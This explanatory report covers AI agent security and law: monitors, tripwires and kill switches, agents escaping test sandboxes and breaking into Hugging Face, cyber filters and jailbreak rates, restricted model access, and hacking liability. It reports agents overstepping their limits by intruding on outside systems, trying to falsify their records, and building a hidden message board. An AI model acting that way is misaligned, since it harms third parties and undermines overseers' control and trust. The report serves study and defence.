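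Some evidence suggests that separate records work. OpenAI reports that when agents tried to falsify their records in July, none of the attempts it found changed the logs that its graders and monitors use. However, a log does not by itself stop an attack, and the logs from long runs can be too big for anyone to read.

Chris Painter, the president of METR, told Congress in October that leading developers now rely almost entirely on AI to monitor and restrain models in tests, because there is so much data (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). The US agencies caution against relying on AI alone for this. Their caution seems justified, since a monitor may share blind spots with the agent it watches, especially if the same company trained both.

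False alarms are another difficulty. Suppose a group of agents takes a million actions, 20 of them out of bounds, and a monitor flags 95% of those 20 and 0.1% of the rest. It will raise 19 real alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so only about one in 54 will be real. Staff will tire of checking them all, as people do with approvals. OpenAI is adding tripwires, which are decoys that no one has a legitimate reason to touch. A fake administrator password would work as a tripwire on Tarnbrook's file server, where the agent has no legitimate reason to go, but not inside the portal, where the agent's job includes trying passwords it finds.

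OpenAI now also monitors the written reasoning of models during training and tests. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of spotting worrying activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they should pause the work. OpenAI believes this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, although the company made this judgement after the break-in, when it knew what to look for.

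An hour is a reasonable response time for a long intrusion. At Hugging Face, agents took about 13 hours from their first command to gain administrator-level access to one group of machines. But an agent at Tarnbrook could take 360 actions in an hour, and deleting the order database takes one. For actions like that, the system should pause the agent automatically and let a person decide whether to resume. A false alarm would then delay the agent's work, which matters little in a test but could matter a great deal if the agent runs something people depend on, such as a water pump. OpenAI is working on a system that ends a test automatically when staff do not answer an alert.

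The agent must also have no access to the controls used to stop it. Tarnbrook can close the gateway, cancel the credentials and switch off the machine, and should practise all three before the test. Large developers need to know everything they are running before they can stop it. OpenAI's staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work using the research model's family, but on 29 July they found another version with a little traffic. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend drills as well as ways to end an agent's activity quickly. According to Johnson, the agencies also want executives more involved in decisions to pause or restart.

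Stopping an agent does not undo what it has done. It may have created accounts, passed on a password or left a program on another machine. After its own incident, the UK institute had to work with the code-sharing site GitHub to remove what an agent had left there and warn affected users, SecurityBrief UK reports. Restarting agents is also risky. In July, agents were back on the internet a day after OpenAI resumed its tests.

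### What governments advise

Most of these measures predate AI agents, and ASD's ACSC tells organisations to treat the security of agents as part of ordinary cybersecurity. Its May 2026 guidance contains more than a hundred recommendations and does not rank them. With 300 staff, Tarnbrook could not carry out half of them. It would probably gain most from a separate copy of the portal, a strict allowlist and good backups, all of which still work when the agent misbehaves and nobody is watching.

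The agencies' broadest advice is to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive, and never to give them unrestricted access. Attacking a live order portal is not low-risk, so a company that followed this advice literally would not let an agent test its real systems, even though criminals may already be using agents against them. Letting the agent test a copy of those systems is a sensible compromise.

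The US guide of October 2026 is for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. Hale (2026) notes in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* that the guide particularly emphasises models not yet released and models with reduced safeguards. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the term that a presidential order of 29 September requires US agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence", so it does not indicate how capable a system is. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which co-wrote the guide, has changed its name accordingly.

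The guide's most useful contribution may be its definitions. A control incident occurs when an agent, without being instructed to, takes significant actions that compromise the limits on its task or human oversight of it. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have led to a control incident. Under these definitions, the message board that OpenAI's agents built in May would have counted as at least a near-miss, and staff would have had a reason to report it to the company's incident leaders. Actions caused by an attacker's prompt injection do not count as control incidents, so a company also needs a way to record those.

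All this advice is voluntary, and more detailed standards are unfinished. The Center had earlier asked the public for views on securing agents to help it write technical guidelines, CIO Dive reported. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* will adapt the agency's existing catalogue of security controls, and an outline was circulated for discussion in January 2026. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continues a NIST series on how agents should prove who they are and what they may do. In November, NIST (2026) published a draft classification of attacks on agents and the defences against them, with comments open until 18 December.

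### Should anyone test models with their safeguards off?

The agents that did the most damage in July were running in tests with their usual filters off. By October, Google and Meta had reported escapes from test environments too. Developers have a good reason to remove the filters. They need to know what a model could do for an attacker who got around its safeguards or stole the model, and a model that refuses a task may look less capable than it is. OpenAI also uses the results to design the safeguards it adds before release.

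The objection to such a test is that it combines a model at its most dangerous with a task that rewards breaking in. The people at risk, such as Hugging Face's customers, have not agreed to it. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes two experts on the UK institute's version, in which the agents also had open internet access. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, calls the experiment "good science and reasonable practice", but thinks purpose-built monitoring should have run from the start. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says "You just don't test without monitoring" and considers the lack of it the common failure in all these incidents.

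Testers can remove some safeguards and keep others. A filter that blocks exploit-writing would ruin a test of that skill, but a monitor that stops an agent from contacting real companies would not, unless the test requires such contact. OpenAI later ran the automatic reviewer from its commercial coding product on a sample of the July runs and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. OpenAI could have used this reviewer during the runs and still measured the models' full ability.

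After the incident, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its riskiest cyber tests and introduced tighter control of internet access, monitoring while tests run, and a review of how it designs tests and their environments. Dunton reports in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* that the institute accepted that active monitoring would have revealed the behaviour sooner. It now wants containment that does not depend on a model choosing not to test its limits. AISI was able to resume most of its testing by 1 October, after work that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre supported.

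Some of the most useful precautions take little effort. Siddik proposes that testers write down the scope, list every tool, credential and route out of the environment, try those routes before the run begins, and name the person who can pause it. Trying to load a public website from inside the environment takes a minute, and would probably have revealed the open connection in Anthropic's tests before Claude used it. That check would not have been enough at OpenAI, where the route to the internet ran through a flaw nobody knew about. OpenAI is building tools that use its own models to attack its research environments regularly and find such flaws. The US agencies advise using AI for such work only where an agent that strays could not harm critical systems.

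## Who may use a model's offensive abilities, and how is that enforced?

A developer that sells a model able to break into networks has to decide which customers may use that ability, and it often can't tell from their requests. Suppose Tarnbrook, the invented pump company, built its order portal on a free program whose code anyone can download. An engineer at Tarnbrook gives the code to a model and writes, "Find the security flaws in this." An intruder sends the same code with the same sentence. The right answer to both is the same list of flaws. The engineer will use it to repair the portal, and the intruder will use it to break in. Security specialists call such an ability dual-use.

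### When is a refusal worth it?

A provider can compare the harm that a refusal prevents with the help it withholds. Let *a* be the share of requests of a certain kind that come from attackers, *H* the average extra harm from answering an attacker, and *B* the average benefit of answering anyone else. Refusing does more good than harm when

a × H > (1 − a) × B

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of requests for a working exploit come from attackers (*a*), that answering an attacker does $10,000 of harm (*H*), and that answering anyone else brings $300 of benefit (*B*). Refusing then prevents an average of $500 of harm per request and loses $285 of benefit, so the provider should refuse. If identity checks cut the attackers' share to 0.1%, refusing prevents only $10 of harm and loses about $300 of benefit, so the provider should answer. An attacker may also be able to get nearly the same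 exploit from another model. If that lowers *H* to $1,000 while the attackers' share is still 5%, refusing prevents $50 of harm and loses $285 of benefit. Nobody has measured these values for real requests, but most providers' rules depend on a guess about one of them.

The rules that Anthropic published for the filters on Claude Fable 5, which it released to the public in June 2026, sort requests into four categories:

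| Category | Examples | What the filters should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, sending out stolen data | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, privilege escalation, lateral movement | Block, until Anthropic can limit access to people it knows to be legitimate |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
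| Benign | Fixing known flaws, analysing logs, responding to an intrusion | Allow, apart from mistakes |

Even the first category contains some techniques that defenders use regularly, such as evading detection. Anthropic blocks them because they help attackers far more.

The engineer's request could fall into either of the middle categories. Fable 5's filters were meant to block searches for flaws that other widely available models could not find, which is a rule about *H*. This rule is hard to apply because the request alone doesn't show how well hidden the flaws are.

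In September, Anthropic adopted a simpler rule for the next version, Fable 5.1. Anyone may use it to search source code, the text that programmers write, but filters block searches of compiled programs, the form that computers run. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that defenders usually have the source code and attackers often don't. The rule is sensible on average, but it lets Tarnbrook's intruder search the portal's code, which is public. It would also stop an engineer from checking the compiled software in a pump controller that Tarnbrook bought from a supplier.

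OpenAI more openly bases its models' answers on who is asking. It has published the answers that customers with different levels of access get when they ask for an exploit of a known flaw in popular web software. A vetted user gets the exploit, while an ordinary user of GPT-5.5 gets a warning or an offer of defensive help, such as a program that checks for the vulnerable version.

### From refusals to bans

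Training a model to refuse bad requests works only if the model can recognise them. Claude failed to do so when spies used it in September 2025, and newer models still have this problem. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, was somewhat more likely than Opus 5, another recent model, to accept claims of permission it could not verify.

Providers therefore add classifiers, separate AI systems that examine the conversation. Fable 5.1 uses two stages. A probe, which reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and passes on whatever seems related to hacking. A second language model then examines those exchanges, and the decision to block is based on both results. On most of Anthropic's products, the older Opus 4.8 answers blocked requests, so an intruder who uses Fable 5.1 for hacking gets roughly the abilities of Opus 4.8.

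Some attacks can be detected only by examining many requests together. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) introduced a rule that the company keeps all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, so that staff can look for these attacks. Anthropic admits that the rule has lost it some goodwill with customers. Monitoring can lead to a ban, as it did for the 832 accounts whose requests Anthropic analysed.

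### How often are the filters wrong?

A filter can miss an attacker or block a defender. SC Media reports that Fable 5's safeguards blocked every offensive task in tests where nobody tried to evade them. An automated attacker given up to 400 turns to get past them succeeded 5.4% of the time. Determined people can sometimes get around any provider's safeguards, and Anthropic doubts that anyone can prevent this completely.

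The more serious worry is a universal jailbreak, a technique that makes a model behave as if it had no safeguards. Outside researchers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for one in Fable 5 before its release and found none, though the UK AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a brief test. The security firm Gray Swan used an automated attacker to put 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions to Fable 5.1, and it got useful information on only two, both dual-use.

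Evidence about wrongly blocked requests is weaker. Anthropic reported at the launch that Fable 5's filters acted in fewer than 5% of sessions, but that figure also covers biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model, so it is little help in judging how the filters treat defenders. If 3% of all sessions concerned security, the filters could divert every one of them and the total could still be below 5%.

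Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told CSO that during his first tests the filters sent routine work to Opus 4.8, including incident response, intruder detection and basic forensics. Anthropic classes incident response as benign, so at least some of these diversions were mistakes by its own standard. One person's early tests can't establish an error rate, but they show that the filters can hinder legitimate security work. A responder at Tarnbrook would still get answers, but they would come from a weaker model while the intruder was active. An intruder running a private model would face no such restriction.

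The filters have since become less strict. Fable 5.1 blocked much less defensive coding than Fable 5, though more than Opus 5. Fable 5.2 followed in November, and *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests. A filter that missed more attacks would also block fewer requests, so the drop is an improvement only if the safeguards are as strong as before, as Anthropic says they are.

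### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations because it did not think any filter was good enough for the model. Anthropic (2026) named 11 partners at the launch of this arrangement, called Project Glasswing, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread before long and wanted the makers of important software to fix what they could first.

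On the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, the software developer Simon Willison argued in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026) that limiting access to the model seemed necessary. Bloomberg News later reported that several people without permission had got into the model that same day, so even a short list of users was hard to enforce.

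About 50 organisations had access by May. In June, Anthropic added another 150 in 15 countries, according to *When AI Agents Attack*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026).

### One model, several levels of access

On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to release such a model publicly. It released such a model 18 days later, after doubling the staff working on the problem. The public received Fable 5, and Glasswing's partners received Mythos 5, the same model without the filters on hacking. This split let Anthropic sell the model's other abilities widely, and it has kept the arrangement for later versions.

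Security professionals outside Glasswing could apply to a separate scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, for models with fewer blocks. In October Anthropic replaced both arrangements with a single three-tier programme, according to its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Higher tiers have fewer blocks but stricter checks. According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), the Defense Access tier covers work such as incident response and malware analysis, and individual researchers can apply. Penetration testing requires Red Team Access, which is open only to organisations. The third tier is Specialized Access.

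All participants must let Anthropic retain their data. By 15 December, those with Defense Access must also adopt a login method that resists phishing and stop using API keys, the codes that let a program use the model. These conditions matter because an intruder who stole a vetted customer's login would also gain access to the less restricted model.

OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, works similarly, giving vetted users of GPT-5.5 help with defensive work that the public version would refuse. Two weeks after releasing that model, OpenAI added GPT-5.5-Cyber, which refuses far fewer requests for work such as penetration testing. The Decoder reports that only vetted defenders of critical infrastructure could use it at first. They also had to accept stronger identity checks and account controls, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tunes GPT-5.5-Cyber for more permissive security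 workflows*.

Vetting lowers the share of attackers among the users, but it doesn't show whether a particular job is legitimate. A security firm that passed the checks could still use the model to attack a company that had not agreed to a test.

### The suspension of June 2026

Three days after the release of Fable 5, the US government overrode Anthropic's decision about who could use it. An export-control directive barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those who worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

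The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several flaws despite its safeguards and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, the directive did very little to reduce what attackers could do.

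The US Commerce Department lifted its restrictions in stages. On 26 June it let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again, Fortune (2026) reported, but kept the restrictions on Fable 5. It lifted all the controls on 30 June, and public access to Fable 5 returned the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* attributes the decision to security commitments by Anthropic. The company promised to let the government test important new models and their safeguards before release, and to report serious jailbreaks quickly. It also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flagged harmless programming requests more often, which inconvenienced ordinary users in order to block a technique that seems to have posed little danger.

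According to CEPA, a think tank, Anthropic says that before the directive it received a 90-minute ultimatum without technical details and no genuine request to cooperate. CEPA notes that this contradicts the White House's account. Most of the public technical evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a product to defend.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that the standard behind the directive, if applied to every company, would essentially stop all releases of advanced models. The argument is convincing if the bypass was as narrow as Anthropic describes, because every model on sale has some weakness of that kind. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent legal process based on technical facts. Nationality is also a poor guide to intent, since the directive shut out people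 defending hospitals in Europe but did not, in itself, bar American criminals.

Csernatoni and Pawlak take the episode as evidence that one government can abruptly change who has access to these models. Their paper, published on 6 July, describes the suspension as still in force. The suspension has ended, but that doesn't weaken their point. European organisations that defend themselves with American models have to plan for suddenly losing access to them.

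### Small companies and open-weight models

Tarnbrook would not have been among Glasswing's first partners. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) objects that restricted releases and export controls concentrate power in a few companies and US agencies. It also raises the concern that keeping models from bad actors will divert money and attention from repairing the weak systems that make attacks so damaging.

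The first partners did make software that almost everyone uses, so Tarnbrook benefits when Microsoft repairs Windows. But none of them will check the code Tarnbrook wrote for its own portal. This objection has lost some force since the spring, because anyone can now search source code with Fable 5.1. Anthropic's larger business customers can also use Claude Security, which uses Mythos 5.1 to find flaws and suggest repairs. Independent researchers who want to test live systems are still at a disadvantage, because Red Team Access is only for organisations.

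Open-weight models are a bigger problem for this approach, because their developers cannot filter requests, monitor users or close accounts. Csernatoni and Pawlak recount that in 2025 a Russian state group used malware that queried an open model during operations against Ukrainian targets. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* adds that Chinese models reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does, and that US export controls cannot restrict them.

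Limits on the best commercial models can therefore only delay attackers. Judging by Kimi K3's test results in July, the delay may be only a few months, but that is valuable if defenders use the time to fix flaws that attackers can't yet find.

### Did defenders use the head start?

The partners found flaws much faster than they fixed them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that they had discovered more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, mostly in their own software, but gives no total for how many they had fixed. The best example of success is Mozilla, which found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

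Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and its figures for these are more detailed:

| Stage reached by 22 May 2026 | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked by a security firm or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers as high or critical | 530 |
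| Fixed | 75 |

Some of the 530 reports were sent without the checks because maintainers had asked to receive reports directly. Of the flaws checked, 91% were real, but the model often overrated their severity. Maintainers had fixed 14% of the serious flaws reported to them, which is about 1% of the number the model first flagged.

The figures come from an early stage, and maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public. Anthropic thinks it missed some repairs that nobody announced, but it acknowledges a shortage of people. Serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked the company to send reports more slowly. When Anthropic expanded the project in June, it planned to shift its support from finding flaws towards fixing them and getting the repairs installed. Progress still seems to have been slow. Security researcher Patrick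 Garrity estimated that by September maintainers had heard about only 10% of the flaws discovered and had fixed fewer than 1%.

The head start is still useful, because if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview without safeguards in April, attackers could have looked for the same flaws while maintainers were working through the reports. But a long list of unfixed flaws is worth stealing, and each fix can show attackers where the flaw was, as it did for the operators of exploit_agent. The head start therefore helps most with software such as Firefox, which normally updates itself, and much less with Tarnbrook's portal, where a technician has to install each update by hand.

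## When is an AI agent's access unlawful, and who is responsible?

A person who uses an AI agent to break into a computer commits much the same crime as one who types the commands. The law is far less clear when an agent breaks in without anyone telling it to, because hacking laws apply to people and mostly require intent. Victims may do better with a civil claim, where carelessness can be enough to establish liability, but courts have barely begun to deal with such cases.

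### What a prosecutor has to prove

Most hacking laws have three elements: someone gains access to a computer, has no permission, and acts with a particular state of mind. The main American statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, and the main British one is the Computer Misuse Act 1990. The Budapest Convention, a Council of Europe treaty, requires the about 80 countries that have joined it to pass similar laws.

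| Law | Access | Permission | State of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFAA, basic offence | Accessing a computer and obtaining information from it | "Without authorization", or beyond it | The access is intentional |
| Computer Misuse Act, section 1 | Making a computer perform any function in order to reach a program or data | The access is unauthorised | The person intends to get access and knows it is unauthorised |
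| Budapest Convention, article 2 | Access to all or part of a computer system | "Without right" | The access is intentional, and countries may also require a dishonest aim |

The British offence does not require the intruder to succeed, so trying a stolen password that no longer works can be a crime.

The US Supreme Court narrowed the second element in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a police database that he was allowed to use only for police work. The Court held that he had not broken the CFAA, comparing permission to a gate that is either up or down. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that people exceed their authorised access when they take information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, but not when they use permitted information for a bad purpose.

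Suppose a sales clerk at Tarnbrook, the invented pump company, copies the customer list for a competitor. If the clerk's account can open the list, the copying may be a breach of contract or theft of a trade secret, but it is not hacking under *Van Buren*. Getting into the engineers' drawings, which the account cannot open, would be hacking. British law is stricter, and courts there have convicted police officers for searching police records for private reasons.

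The Supreme Court left open whether a written rule is enough to put a computer system off limits, or whether a technical barrier such as a password is required. This question matters more for AI agents than for human employees, because developers and users often set an agent's limits only in a prompt.

### An attacker launches the agent

The intruder who sends an agent to steal Tarnbrook's drawings is an easy case, because the intruder has no permission, knows it and wants to get in. It makes no difference that the agent chose the route while the intruder was asleep.

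Who chose the victim probably doesn't matter much either. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, cite the case of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him. A US appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991. The people behind exploit_agent, the system Google discovered in November 2026, could therefore hardly defend themselves by arguing that software picked their targets.

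Prompt injection is slightly harder to classify as unauthorised access. An attacker who hides an instruction in a fault report gets Tarnbrook's own agent to open files on the company's server, without the attacker ever logging in. The British wording covers this well, because the attacker has made a computer perform a function in order to reach data. An American prosecutor would have to show that the attacker "accessed" the server through somebody else's agent. A court would probably accept that, though a recent ruling on shopping agents gives the defence an argument against it.

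### A customer's agent enters a site that forbids it

Amazon told Perplexity, an AI company, that its AI products could not use the Amazon store. Perplexity later released its Comet browser anyway, with an optional assistant that can search and buy things in a shopper's account. It declined to label the assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and a similar California statute.

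In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order pending trial, against Perplexity. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), she ordered the company to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems and destroy the data they had collected there. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*. In that case, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held a company liable for continuing to use Facebook accounts after Facebook told it to stop, even though the account holders had given it permission.

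On 4 August the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction because of how Comet works. The browser on the shopper's computer loads a page from Amazon, and the assistant sends a screenshot of it to Perplexity's servers. Those servers send back instructions, such as where to click, and the shopper's browser carries them out. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that the CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer. The judges took that to mean a person and regarded the assistant as a tool, so they treated the shopper as the one accessing Amazon. The California claim failed for the same reason.

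At the hearing in June, one of the judges, Eric Tung, had suggested a different reading. Stockopedia reports him saying that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers itself. On that reading, Perplexity would need Amazon's permission as well as the shopper's. The digital rights group EFF, which filed a brief in the case, considers the court's final reading legally and technically correct.

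The judges also worried that a broader reading could make criminals of shoppers who merely used an AI browser. Courts are supposed to resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

The ruling is narrow. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," the judges wrote (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable under other laws. They also left open whether a supplier is "accessing" a website when its agent contacts the site from the supplier's own servers, as many agents now do. The same purchase could therefore be lawful through an agent on a laptop and unlawful through one in a data centre, although the shopper and the shop would see little difference. Where the agent runs seems a poor long-term test, but it may be the best courts can do with a law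 from 1986.

The ruling also doesn't settle whether the shopper had permission. Under *Van Buren*, a shopper with a valid password seems to be authorised to use the account, so sending an agent to use it looks more like a breach of Amazon's terms than a crime. In comments on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman sees no easy answer. If websites can create legal barriers by writing them into their terms, ordinary people may break rules they have never read. But Amazon had made its wishes clear, and a site sometimes needs the law to keep out hostile traffic.

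The Ninth Circuit left its decision in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon returned to the lower court and on 21 September filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The accusation could matter a great deal if it concerns how Comet reaches Amazon, because the appeal depended on that. Amazon had meanwhile blocked Meta's assistant, Muse, by technical means.

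Contract claims can be effective. LinkedIn lost an appeal over whether a company called hiQ was hacking when it copied LinkedIn's public pages, as Ropes & Gray note, but later won $500,000 and a permanent ban because hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement.

Tarnbrook could likewise ban agents in the terms of its order portal and sue a customer who used one. If the customer's agent found a way to read other customers' orders, it would have accessed data that was closed to the customer. The customer might then be in the same position as OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026.

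### An agent breaks in on its own initiative

Alston & Bird (2026) observe that a human who knowingly did what OpenAI's agents did would have committed a crime. The difficulty is finding a person who had the state of mind the crime requires.

The first element is less of a problem. If an agent is a tool, whoever runs it does the accessing. OpenAI ran these agents on its own machines and they reached Hugging Face from there, so the feature of Comet that saved Perplexity would not help OpenAI. Hugging Face had also plainly given no permission.

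Nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the agents to enter Hugging Face. The agents remarked that doing so was outside their task, which would be damning evidence against a human defendant. But US law normally judges a company's intent by what its employees intended, and an agent is not an employee. Prosecutors can't charge the agent either, because it is not a legal person.

Cohen and colleagues think that prosecutors could still use the part of the CFAA that covers reckless damage. They argue that OpenAI removed safeguards from a very capable model, told it to exploit software flaws and left it a limited connection to the outside world, which could amount to ignoring a known risk. A weakness in their argument is that this part of the statute applies to someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without permission, so recklessness is enough for the damage but not for the access.

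The two older cases they cite don't quite fill the gap, because OpenAI did not send its agents to Hugging Face. Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers, even if he didn't mean it to do so much harm. In a 2021 civil case, Porsche had deliberately sent a car the update that allegedly damaged its system.

A prosecutor would have a much better case with evidence that someone at OpenAI realised agents were getting into other companies' systems and let them continue. No such evidence has been published, although staff did let the test run on after the alarm in June. The blog post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* raises the possibility of criminal recklessness on the grounds that OpenAI had co-authored a paper predicting such behaviour. But a general prediction is weaker evidence than knowledge of an attack in progress.

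According to the legal news site Above the Law, OpenAI has a very good case that neither it nor its staff are criminally responsible. That seems right on the facts disclosed so far. A June 2026 presidential order tells US prosecutors to prioritise hacking with AI, including the use of agents to take data for a later unlawful purpose. The order affects which cases they pursue, but they must still prove every element of the offence.

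British law has the same gap. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) notes that section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act requires an intent to secure unauthorised access, and asks whether it should be a crime to release a dangerous system recklessly or negligently. The Act already punishes some reckless damage to computers, but only when the person responsible knows the act is unauthorised. These requirements of intent and knowledge would also protect the UK AI Security Institute, whose test agents attacked strangers' projects that July.

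### Who would have to pay?

A victim who wants compensation has more options than a prosecutor. Suppose the security firm that tests Tarnbrook's portal uses an agent built on another company's model. The agent follows a link to Tarnbrook's payroll supplier, finds a way in and copies the pay records of 5,000 people. The supplier could try to sue three companies:

| Company | The supplier's best argument | The likely defence |
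|---|---|---|
| Tarnbrook, the customer | It ordered the test and left the link open | It hired specialists and did not control the agent |
| The security firm, which ran the agent | It did not block the agent's route to other companies | Nobody could have expected the agent to find that route |
| The model's developer | Its model leaves its task too readily | The firm chose the tools, the task and the network limits |

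Negligence is the most natural claim. The supplier has to show that a company owed it a duty of care, fell short of reasonable care and so caused its loss. US judges sometimes treat a precaution as reasonable when

B < P × L

where *B* is what the precaution costs, *P* is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and *L* is the size of that harm. Say that a gateway allowing traffic only to the portal costs $2,000, and that a break-in at the supplier would do $400,000 of damage. If the gateway removes a 2% risk, it saves $8,000 on average, and the firm was careless not to use one. If the risk is only 0.2%, it saves $800, and the firm has a good defence.

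The case therefore depends largely on what the firm should have known about the risk. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was the developer, operator and user, so it can't shift the blame to another party in one of those roles. It also had warnings in May and June. According to a commentary in Lawfare, OpenAI's first account described something other than negligence or a badly configured sandbox. The missed warnings recorded in the later technical report make that description harder to defend.

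*Delegating to Machines*, a legal presentation, points out that under the leading summary of US agency law, an agent must be a person with legal capacity. An AI agent doesn't qualify. An employer usually has to pay for harm that employees do in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful, but the payroll supplier could not rely on this rule to avoid proving carelessness. The security firm also could not escape liability by arguing that its agent was acting for its own purposes, as an employer sometimes can with an employee.

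Under product liability law, a developer could be liable for a defective model without proof of carelessness. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Florida made such a claim in June over harm to ChatGPT users. A hacked company is in a worse position than an injured person because many US courts refuse to award compensation for purely financial losses under product liability or negligence. The EU's new product liability rules, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product, but only individuals can claim under them. They also cover only products on the market, which would exclude the unreleased model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

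The CFAA also allows civil claims for losses of at least $5,000 in a year. These claims raise the same problem of intent, and the statute expressly bars claims for negligently designed software.

### California v. OpenAI

California avoided most of these obstacles when it sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office relies on state laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. Neither generally requires proof that OpenAI intended to break in anywhere, and the state itself need not have lost money.

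The state argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict controls and constant monitoring, and that the danger continues. According to the state, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and has answered subpoenas mostly with public information and heavily edited documents.

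Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. The state is also seeking civil penalties, which can reach $2,500 for each violation of the unfair competition law, so the total would depend on what counts as one violation.

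OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said in a statement that the suit appears to single out one company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to OpenAI's published reports, its stronger safeguards and its new framework for identifying misaligned behaviour. Incidents at other labs are a weak defence to a claim that OpenAI was careless or misleading. The improvements help the company more, because a judge who thinks the danger has passed has less reason to order changes.

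California and OpenAI both face awkward facts. California alleges that OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, but according to OpenAI's technical report, an alarm on its own network led to the discovery. The earlier alarm that staff decided not to act on may be better evidence for the state than either version. To prove nuisance, the state must also show a threat to the public at large, and the attack on Hugging Face, though serious, was mainly on one company.

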